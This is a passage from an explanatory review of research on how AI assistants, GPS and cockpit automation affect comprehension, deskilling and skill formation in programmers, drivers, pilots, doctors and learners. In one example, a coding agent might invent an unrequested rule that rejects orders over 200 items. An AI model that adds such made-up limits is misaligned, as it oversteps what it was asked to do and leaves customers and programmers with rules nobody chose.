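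The near tie may reflect two opposing effects. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that starting from a better program raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, while weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. The remaining difference was 6 or 7 points in the agent's favour. This explanation is less certain than the comparison of the groups, because the researchers assigned the tools at random but could not assign how well each student understood the code. Agent users also had to switch to the chatbot after a five-minute warm-up, whereas the others already knew it well.

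The students had first taken a quiz on web programming. Among agent users, those with low quiz scores submitted programs as accurate as those of students with high scores, but they knew less about the code afterwards. A teacher or an employer who saw only the finished games could not have told the two groups apart. Programmers with more general skill evidently learn more about a program while an agent writes it.

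How students reviewed the edits was also related to what they knew. Six sometimes typed a new request without looking at the last changes, which accepted those changes automatically. They averaged 62% on the questions, compared with 78% for the seven who sometimes accepted edits one file at a time. The second group had also done better on the first quiz (71% against 60%). The link persisted after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but the groups were very small and students chose how to review. Even those who went file by file scored below the average chatbot user.

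Students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy. The chatbot group also favoured the agent for new tasks, rating it 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.7 for having the chatbot again and 1.9 for having neither. They rated the option of switching between the two slightly higher than the agent alone, at 4.1. One student admitted to rarely reviewing the agent's work despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run.

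The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an older model than the ones the researchers used to write the questions and mark the programs. A stronger agent might need fewer requests and so give its user even less contact with the code, or it might write code that is easier to follow. No group worked without AI, because the researchers doubted that students would obey a ban. The experiment therefore compares an agent with a deliberately limited chatbot, and can't show how either compares with working without AI.

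### Code written by hand

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) supplies the missing comparison, though with a chat assistant instead of an agent. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with the assistant, and only read the description of a third task. When both programs passed the researchers' tests, the researchers planted four errors in each, and five in a previously unseen solution to the third task. They then asked the participant to find the errors without running the code.

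People found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with the assistant and 66.9% in unfamiliar code. They spent about two minutes on their own code, two and a half on the assisted code and just over four on the unfamiliar code. So they knew the assisted code less well than code they had written alone, but much better than code they had never seen.

Participants took nearly 25 minutes to write code alone and about 14 and a half with the assistant. Looking for errors afterwards took only half a minute longer with the assisted code. On tasks this small, a person could spend some of the ten minutes saved on a more careful check and still finish much sooner than they would have alone. But the participants missed 20% of the errors in the assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own, so the extra half minute was not enough to close the gap.

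People said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the assisted code. Remembering the original helped because it had been correct and the researchers had changed it afterwards. Memory would also help if an agent damaged a working program during a later edit, but not if the mistake had been in the code from the start.

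Not everyone noticed the difference, either. Of the 33 people who rated their understanding before searching for errors, 18 gave both programs the same rating and 12 rated their own code higher. Higher ratings went with faster error-finding, so these impressions had some value, unlike those of the walkers in Zurich.

An assistant does not always reduce what people know. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they spent half as long on the first part of the task and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 52% on questions about the application without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate loss, and the second round should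 have been easier because the students had already worked with the application.

These questions were mostly about existing code, whereas students in the other two experiments answered questions about code they had just produced. Someone who adds a feature by hand learns about the new lines by writing them but may learn little about the other 3,800. Copilot users with above-average comprehension went back an average of 10.8 times to look at code they had written or inserted, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. Looking again may have helped them understand, or students who already understood more may have found it more worthwhile to look.

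### Streets must be remembered, but code can be reread

In both the Zurich walking and zic-zac-zoe experiments, the groups had similar general skill, and nobody knew what the later test would cover. The people who had done more of the choosing or writing themselves ended up knowing more about that particular route or program.

The comparison fails because a programmer who has forgotten the code can open the file and read it again, whereas a walker at the friend's door has to remember the second turn, or at least recognise it on arrival, to avoid taking the wrong street. Programmers seldom have to answer questions about code that is mostly out of sight, as Balepur and colleagues asked students to do. When the students extended their programs with the code in front of them, agent users did about as well as the others. The Zurich result is therefore closer to a real failure than the comprehension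 scores are.

Reading takes time, though, and may not be enough. In Oertel and colleagues' study, participants spent twice as long on a short piece of unfamiliar code as on their own and still missed a third of the errors. An agent can change dozens of files in one run, and a programmer who has to read them all loses much of the time the agent saved.

Some of what a programmer needs to know isn't in the files. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) uses the researcher Storey's term "intent debt" for the loss of recorded goals and reasons. Suppose a program rejects any order of more than 200 items. Anyone who reads the code can see the rule, but can't tell whether the customer's warehouse needs it or the agent made it up. A programmer who wrote the rule might remember the reason for it, but one who accepted it among forty other changes never learned the reason and will have to ask the customer.

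## Losing a skill once held: drivers, pilots and doctors

A programmer who reads code well can check unfamiliar code, and a walker who can use a map can find the way back in a strange town. Many people worry that assistants weaken these general skills. Deskilling is the decline, through lack of practice, of a skill a person once had. It does more damage than forgetting one route because it weakens a person's ability to check any route.

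To prove that an assistant causes deskilling, researchers need to test people's skill without it before and after a long period of use, and to run the same tests on people who did not use it.

Effect of the assistant = (change in users' unaided score) − (change in non-users' unaided score)

Suppose users' scores fall from 80 to 70 and non-users' scores fall from 80 to 76 (invented figures). The assistant's effect is a loss of 6 points, because users would have lost the other 4 anyway. Ideally, researchers would also assign the assistant at random. Research on drivers, pilots and doctors mostly falls short of this standard, in different ways.

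### Drivers who use satellite navigation

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), from Montreal, is the best-known long-term study. It tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week. Interviewers estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, and the drivers then learned two mazes on a computer.

In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with mountains and pyramids in the distance. Drivers saw two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one led to an object. They could learn where the path lay in the landscape ("a bit to the right of the pyramids") or learn a response ("when I see the pyramids, go left"). The researchers then paired each path with its neighbour on the other side. Going left could now be wrong, but a driver who knew where the path lay could still find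 it.

Drivers with more GPS hours did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs (r = −0.22). They also drew poorer maps of the other maze (r = −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks there (r = −0.26). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and a value of −0.22 means that GPS hours account for about 5% of the variation between people. GPS hours had no detectable relation to how quickly people learned either maze. Of the 33 correlations between GPS habits and performance, nine were statistically significant, and all nine linked GPS use to worse performance.

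One round of testing can't show that anyone has lost a skill. Dahmani and Bohbot invited everyone back about three years later, but they had not originally planned to, and only 13 people came. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had changed for the worse relative to the others on the second trial with the new pairs (r = −0.68) and on map drawing (r = −0.52).

This is the closest of the Montreal results to a before-and-after test, but it is fragile. With 13 people, the plausible range for the first of those correlations runs from −0.91 to −0.10. The results also don't match the earlier ones well. Lifetime GPS hours were correlated with lower scores on the first trial but hardly at all on the second (r = −0.08), whereas later GPS use was correlated with a worse change in scores on the second trial but hardly at all with the change on the first (r = 0.05). All 13 people had used GPS,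 so the study compares heavier users with lighter ones. The correlations would look the same if the heavier users' scores had not changed while the lighter users improved because they had seen the mazes before.

### Do poor navigators simply use GPS more?

People who get lost easily have a good reason to use a navigation app. If they use one more than other people do, GPS users will score worse on navigation tests even if GPS doesn't harm anyone's ability to navigate.

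Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by asking drivers to rate their own sense of direction. The ratings were unrelated to lifetime GPS hours (r = 0.07), and from this they concluded that heavy users had not turned to GPS to make up for a poor sense of direction. But the ratings were a poor measure of ability. They had no detectable relation to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did slightly worse when the paths were in new pairs. A person can be a poor navigator without knowing it and still find GPS useful. In the follow-up, the plausible range for the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the data were consistent with almost any relationship between the two.

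In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) studied 249 people, some of whom also had to learn the layout of a virtual environment. People who felt more dependent on GPS learned the layout less well, rated their sense of direction lower and were more anxious about finding their way. Topete and colleagues note that GPS might weaken navigation skills, weak navigators might rely more on GPS, or each might reinforce the other. People of all abilities reported using GPS less in places they knew, and using it most often to estimate traffic and arrival times. Even people who remember the streets well can't estimate traffic from memory, so hours of GPS use overstate how much navigating people have handed over.

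The reverse explanation, that people with a poor sense of direction come to rely on GPS, fits the feeling of dependence better than it fits hours of use. In Montreal, drivers who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction lower (r = −0.58), but drivers who used it for more hours did not. A courier may use GPS for thousands of hours because of the job, whereas someone who reports feeling helpless without it is also describing their confidence.

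Older drivers learned to find their way before navigation apps existed, so any weakness is more likely to be a lost skill than one never learned. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) reports on 895 drivers with an average age of 71 and about 49 years of driving experience. Those who used GPS more often were less confident about finding their way, but they did not do detectably worse on tests of orientation and memory. GPS users also drove more, about 6,900 miles a year compared with 5,500 for non-users, which would be expected if unsure drivers used GPS to keep driving. The study tested people only once and asked how often they currently used GPS, not how many years they had relied on it.

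### What the pooled GPS studies add

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18.

| What the studies measured | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding (choosing and following routes) | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

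The strongest relation is with how people rate their own ability. The wayfinding result is the closest to the skill a driver needs when the phone dies, but it is too imprecise to show harm or benefit. Miola and colleagues judged 69% of the studies to be at moderate or high risk of bias.

The figure of −0.18 also combines two kinds of study. In one, people used GPS for a single journey and were then tested on what they knew about the area, which measures knowledge of the work at hand rather than general skill. Across the six experiments of this broad type, people did better with GPS in two, better with the alternative in two, and no differently in two. In the other kind, people reported how much they used GPS in daily life, and all five studies found that heavier users knew less. Only this second kind gave consistent results, but it can't show whether the GPS use or the weak navigation came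 first.

In one of the six experiments, by Fajnerová and colleagues (2018), one group used GPS for three months and another had no aid. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ in how well they could estimate directions. Miola and colleagues rate this study at high risk of bias, and three months is short compared with a decade of following a phone. But the study tested the causal question more directly than the surveys did.

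### Airline pilots without their computers

Pilots are better subjects than drivers in one respect, because they have to prove their skills before they get the job. In a 1971 study of how long those skills last, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their place in them.

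Those pilots had stopped flying altogether. Airline pilots keep flying, but computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether the same skills also fade for them. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away one kind of automation at a time.

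First, the pilots steered by hand along a route that the flight computer still displayed. Next, they had to navigate without that computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. All 16 had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Finally, the researchers gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the system that normally announces such faults.

| Task | Significant errors |
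|---|---|
| Hold the assigned speed on arrival, by hand | 7 of 48 attempts (4 of 48 on autopilot) |
| Hold the assigned altitude on arrival, by hand | 5 of 48 attempts (1 of 48 on autopilot) |
| Set the correct course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Avoid following a faulty altimeter off the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 pilots |
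| Avoid following a faulty airspeed reading towards a stall | 15 of 16 pilots |

The pilots could still control the plane by hand fairly well. On arrival, the difference between flying by hand and on autopilot was small enough to be due to chance. Navigation was much worse, and only one pilot completed that part without any of the errors the researchers counted. The pilots still knew how to work the radios, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, but they lost track of the flight. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

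When an instrument failed, nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but fewer compared it with another instrument. There was a working altimeter on the other side of the cockpit, but five pilots showed no sign of looking at it, and all five flew off their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was faulty, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they had the problem under control.

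### Why checking depends on the weaker skills

To see that a flight computer is taking the aircraft to the wrong point, a pilot needs their own estimate of the aircraft's position. They also need to know what should come next, so they can tell when the computer has skipped a step. If an instrument is wrong, they have to suspect it and know which other instrument to check it against. Manual flying skill doesn't help with these checks, but it becomes useful once the pilot has decided that the computer is wrong and takes over. A pilot who handles the aircraft well but has a poor sense of position could therefore fly smoothly along the wrong route.

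The officers of the Royal Majesty also had an independent source of position on the bridge but didn't compare it with the GPS. The altimeter test shows that experienced people can make this mistake even when they already suspect a fault.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills in practice by following along while the computer flies, and lose them otherwise. That may be right, but they recorded the thoughts and the errors in the same simulator session. A pilot who was tired or distracted that day would have reported more wandering thoughts and made more mistakes without having lost any skill over the years.

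The study also had no scores from before these pilots began using automation and no comparison group of pilots who flew without it. Recognising a failed instrument may always have been harder for them than holding an altitude, even before they used automation. Three of the 16 did not report much early training in puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have had the skill. Pilots who still practised such readings at their airlines did no better than the rest, perhaps because that practice covers only a few familiar failures.

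### Does hand flying really last?

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found more decline in manual flying skill than Casner and colleagues did. They asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an approach by hand, using only the basic instruments to stay on the radio beam that leads to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, strayed further from the beam than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or years since flight school.

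Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted. Casner and colleagues recorded an error only if a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or went fully off course. Haslbeck and Hoermann also measured the size of smaller deviations. A pilot who drifts slightly without leaving the beam would look fine by the first standard but rusty by the second. The standards for an airline pilot's licence fall in between. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They performed all five below the US licensing standard, although they believed they were still highly skilled.

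Besides using automation differently, long-haul pilots take off and land less often than short-haul pilots, so they would get less practice at approaches even without an autopilot. This result supports the claim that hand-flying skill fades without practice, but it is weaker evidence of how much automation contributes to the loss.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, later paid for a study of the mental skills. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, compared three groups of eight airline pilots. One group was still flying, another had been away for 6 to 12 months, and the third had been away for one to two years. All flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

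Pilots who had been away still knew how an aircraft behaves and what a normal flight profile looks like. They had more trouble remembering how the flight computer and autopilot work together, and where to find information in the computer. Some knew, for instance, that the computer could show exactly how far they were above or below the planned path, but couldn't remember which page showed it. Their ability to gather information, combine it and make estimates also seemed to suffer more than their ability to plan or communicate.

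Knowledge of the automation itself was among the first things pilots lost, which casts doubt on the idea that a person can always step in when the automation fails. A pilot who can fly but has forgotten what a particular autopilot mode does will have difficulty telling a fault from normal behaviour.

Eleven of the pilots who had been away were retested five months later, and several had new difficulties. Two forgot to set the autopilot to capture the landing beam, and one had to abandon a landing because the aircraft wasn't ready. The researchers did not retest the pilots who were still flying, so nobody knows how much of this came from the extra time away. In the first round, half of the 24 pilots had also struggled to enter and check a holding pattern, regardless of how recently they had flown. The study can show how knowledge fades, but because the groups differed in time away from flying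 and not in how much automation they had used, it can't show whether automation is a cause.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a survey of US health workers reported by Scientific American in 2026, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. This worry is most often based on a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered four clinics that introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The system was then on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

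Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, with the AI off, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

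Unlike most of the GPS and aviation studies, this one measured the same people before they used the tool. But it had no comparison group of clinics that did not introduce AI, so the researchers could not see whether detection fell there too, and there are good reasons to think it might have.

On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The mix of patients may also have changed. Adjusting for age and sex did not shrink the fall, but the clinics had not recorded why 37% of the patients needed the examination.

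Another hint is that detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had managed before they had any AI, although a meta-analysis of randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection by about 8 points. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors in them also examine some patients without AI and may already have become worse at doing so. But a busier clinic, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered detection after the AI was introduced, both with and without its help.

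The fall was also oddly fast. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, yet their detection rate dropped by a fifth within a few months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much that quickly for unrelated reasons. The same argument makes it harder to believe that their skill faded through lack of practice, especially as they were still examining hundreds of patients without AI. The researchers guess that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, they still had the skill but were looking less hard, which a reminder might reverse, though the harm to a patient whose adenoma was missed would be the same.

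Some of the fall may also be a return to normal. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest, as tends to happen after an unusually good three months. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

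### The follow-up studies

In June 2026, a Norwegian team published *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI, across 5,013 examinations. The team counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

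| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors found more with the AI, and did not fall below their starting level after it was removed. Their apparent gain, from 31.9% before the AI to 36.3% after its removal, almost disappears when the analysis accounts for differences between the doctors, because three with low starting rates did few examinations in the last phase.

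Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI permanently, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the harm may be real but temporary. The AI also made no detectable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while it was on, and they may have paid it little attention. If so, they had little opportunity to lose a skill by using it.

The Norwegian result is not precise enough to rule out harm. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The study had no comparison group either, and doctors early in their careers would have been improving anyway, which could hide a loss.

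A study from Japan is evidence against the idea that the harm appears only while doctors switch back and forth. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors worked both with and without it. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced stayed good, and the others showed no significant change. Ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some loss, but a drop as steep as the Polish one would probably still have shown.

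*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the examinations without AI. It suggests that the markings on the screen may draw attention to tiny growths at the expense of serious ones. This happens while the AI is on, so it isn't evidence of deskilling, but it means that a doctor could keep up a good overall detection rate while getting worse at finding the most dangerous growths.

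### Which evidence best supports a causal claim

The evidence is strongest for pilots, although none of these studies measured them before and after they began using automation. The 1971 experiment showed that people lose procedural skills within months of stopping practice. Casner's pilots had stopped navigating by hand because a computer did it for them, and they were weak at the tasks that this lack of practice should affect. Haslbeck and Hoermann independently found that recent practice predicts performance better than experience does. Evidence about not flying at all may not apply to flying with a computer, because a pilot who watches the computer closely still gets some practice.

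Medicine comes second because its results conflict, although its studies have the best designs of the three. They compared the same doctors before and after they started using AI, on thousands of real patients. The fall in the Polish study is too large to ignore but has too many possible causes to attribute to AI, and the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no decline. Medicine could quickly move to first place if researchers introduced AI to clinics in a random order and measured unaided detection at all of them throughout.

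The evidence for skill loss is weakest for satellite navigation, although it has by far the most users. Most of that evidence comes from testing people once, after they had chosen how much to use GPS. The only direct before-and-after evidence in Montreal comes from 13 people, and the three-month experiment found no effect. Long-term GPS use may well weaken navigation skill, which presumably needs practice like any other, but researchers have not yet separated that effect from the tendency of unsure drivers to use GPS more.

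## Never gaining the skill: learning with an assistant

The airline pilots who struggled to navigate by hand had all once learned how, but a trainee who has an assistant from the first day may never learn. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call this failure to acquire a skill that should have developed "never-skilling" and distinguish it from deskilling.

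Never gaining a skill is harder to notice than losing one. A pilot whose skills have declined may remember having been better, and the airline may have old test results to compare. Newcomers start near zero, so testing them before and after a year with an assistant will almost certainly show progress. Any shortfall shows only when they are compared with people who learned some other way. Meanwhile, their work looks competent. Tsim and colleagues describe a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. A supervisor who read only the note would not have seen the problem.

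Newcomers are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can recruit people who don't yet know something, randomly assign some of them an assistant, and test everyone afterwards. Research on learning with an assistant therefore includes randomised experiments, which research on drivers and pilots mostly lacks, but most of these experiments lasted only about an hour.

### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

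In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) came closest to testing how people learn on the job. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran, and the second was to fetch records and handle any that were missing. All of them had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant, based on the now superseded GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and said that a quiz would follow.

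Nobody could use AI for the quiz. Its 14 questions covered seven concepts from the tasks and came in three kinds:

- Debugging questions asked what was wrong with a piece of code.
- Code-reading questions asked what a piece of code did.
- Conceptual questions asked about the ideas behind the library.

Shen and Tamkin chose these questions to measure the skills a person needs to supervise an AI system's code. That person has to see that the code is wrong, work out why, and know whether it uses the library as its makers intended. They left out questions that required writing code, since anyone who forgets the exact form of a command can look it up.

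The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap in raw marks was 4.15 out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.010). The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

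The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This surprised the researchers, since the assistant could have done both tasks by itself. The saving was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The time limit may also hide some of the saving, since four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, while everyone who had it finished.

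In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the assistant clearly saved time, and the gap in quiz scores was larger. People without the assistant lost time on ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main experiment. The lack of a time saving in the main experiment is therefore specific to a short task with good instructions, and is weak evidence of how much time assistants save programmers in general.

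People in the assistant group had some idea of what they had missed. They rated their own learning lower than the other group, and some wrote that they had felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the library. But an employer would have seen only that they all finished the task.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users into six patterns.

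| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Asked the assistant again and again to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
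| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Code, then comprehension | Had the code written, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The researchers assigned access to the assistant at random, but people chose how to use it, so the table is not a reliable guide to how best to use the assistant. A programmer who already understands how programs handle several tasks at once can ask a precise question about a concept, while one who is lost may have little choice but to paste in an error message and ask for a fix. The slowest group also had the lowest scores, as one would expect if its members were struggling from the start. If they were, the quiz scores partly reflect what people knew beforehand.

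The groups are also very small. The 86% average comes from two people, and if one had scored 40 points lower, it would have been 66%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which examines practice with AI in elite skill formation, treats the assistant's overall effect in this experiment as causal but the differences between patterns as only descriptive. Anthropic's summary also draws no causal link between the patterns and the scores.

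Even so, the patterns suggest that people can learn while using an assistant. The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without an assistant, and took no longer. The most interesting comparison is between the first and last rows, because both groups let the assistant write the code and differed mainly in whether they asked about it afterwards. A simple way to test whether those questions made the difference would be to tell half of a large group to ask them.

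### What the errors may have taught

People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people who had it. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, only two had worked without the assistant.

Many of the errors were typing mistakes, and fixing them taught nobody anything about Trio. Others involved concepts central to the library. In this kind of programming, a function that may have to wait for something must be called with the word "await" in front of it. If the programmer leaves the word out, the function doesn't run, and Python prints a warning that it was "never awaited". To get rid of the warning, the programmer has to learn what the call produced instead of a result and what "await" does with it. The quiz tested this knowledge. Someone whose assistant put the word in the right place got a working program and had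 no reason to wonder why the word was there.

Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group got better at debugging by fixing errors alone. This fits the wide gap on the debugging questions and the good scores of those who asked the assistant only about concepts, since they made many errors and fixed them without help. But it remains a hypothesis, because the groups differed not only in their errors but also in how long they coded, with people who had the assistant spending much less time actively coding.

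Time at the keyboard probably doesn't explain the difference, though. Nine people retyped the assistant's code, and nine pasted it in. Those who retyped it took about as long as people without an assistant but scored no better than those who pasted it. Requiring trainees to retype what the assistant gives them would therefore slow them down and probably teach them little.

Shen and Tamkin expect a coding agent to do more harm than a chat assistant because it requires even less of its user, but they did not test an agent. Balepur and colleagues found that students who used an agent knew their own programs less well, but knowing one program is different from knowing how to work with a library.

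### Giving up sooner

Working through errors also takes patience, which an assistant might affect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults from an online research platform. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with each problem and its solution already loaded, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

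The second experiment repeated the first with changes, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

| Final problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved: earlier AI users | Solved: others | Skipped: earlier AI users | Skipped: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

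The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the AI could pass this test by asking it for answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the AI. Those left in the group without AI were therefore likely to be better at fractions before the final problems.

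Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared. They excluded about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave people without AI a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did, in case the sudden change on the screen had put people off. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

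For fractions, the evidence that people give up sooner comes mostly from the flawed experiment. The evidence from the reading experiment is stronger (p = 0.008). In that experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

In the second experiment, the losses were concentrated among people who had used the AI to get answers. They made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked the AI for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had it. People who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%.

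That last figure gives reason to doubt that the others are effects of how people used the AI. People who ignored the AI practised fractions alone, just as the control group did, yet they solved 12 points more. Ignoring an assistant can hardly teach anyone more than not having one, so these people were presumably better at fractions or more motivated. The people who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups had done about equally well on the early problems, but those were few and easy. Liu and colleagues also say that these differences are not necessarily causal.

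Participants did the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI, in a session that lasted about 15 minutes. The control group may have done better simply because they had just practiced on a dozen problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while the people who asked for answers had not. Most adults learned fractions at school, and a few minutes of asking for answers is unlikely to have made them forget. The gap could disappear by the next morning or after a little practice.

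Liu and colleagues offer two explanations that would matter more over time. One is that once answers arrive in seconds, working something out may feel slower and harder than it used to. The other is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can manage alone. The experiments tested neither explanation, and the researchers say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

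It is also uncertain whether Liu and colleagues' control group avoided AI, because they worked on their own computers and the researchers could only ask them not to use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, a quarter to a third of the people who had agreed to work without AI used it anyway, and this stopped only on a platform that allowed screen recording. In Liu and colleagues' study, such AI use on the final problems would have inflated the gap if it happened in the control group, and narrowed it if people who had just lost the AI opened another one.

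### A month of checking the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for longer, on a kind of checking task. In three sessions over four weeks, people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged them again. They finished by judging new items alone. Of the 105 people who joined, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

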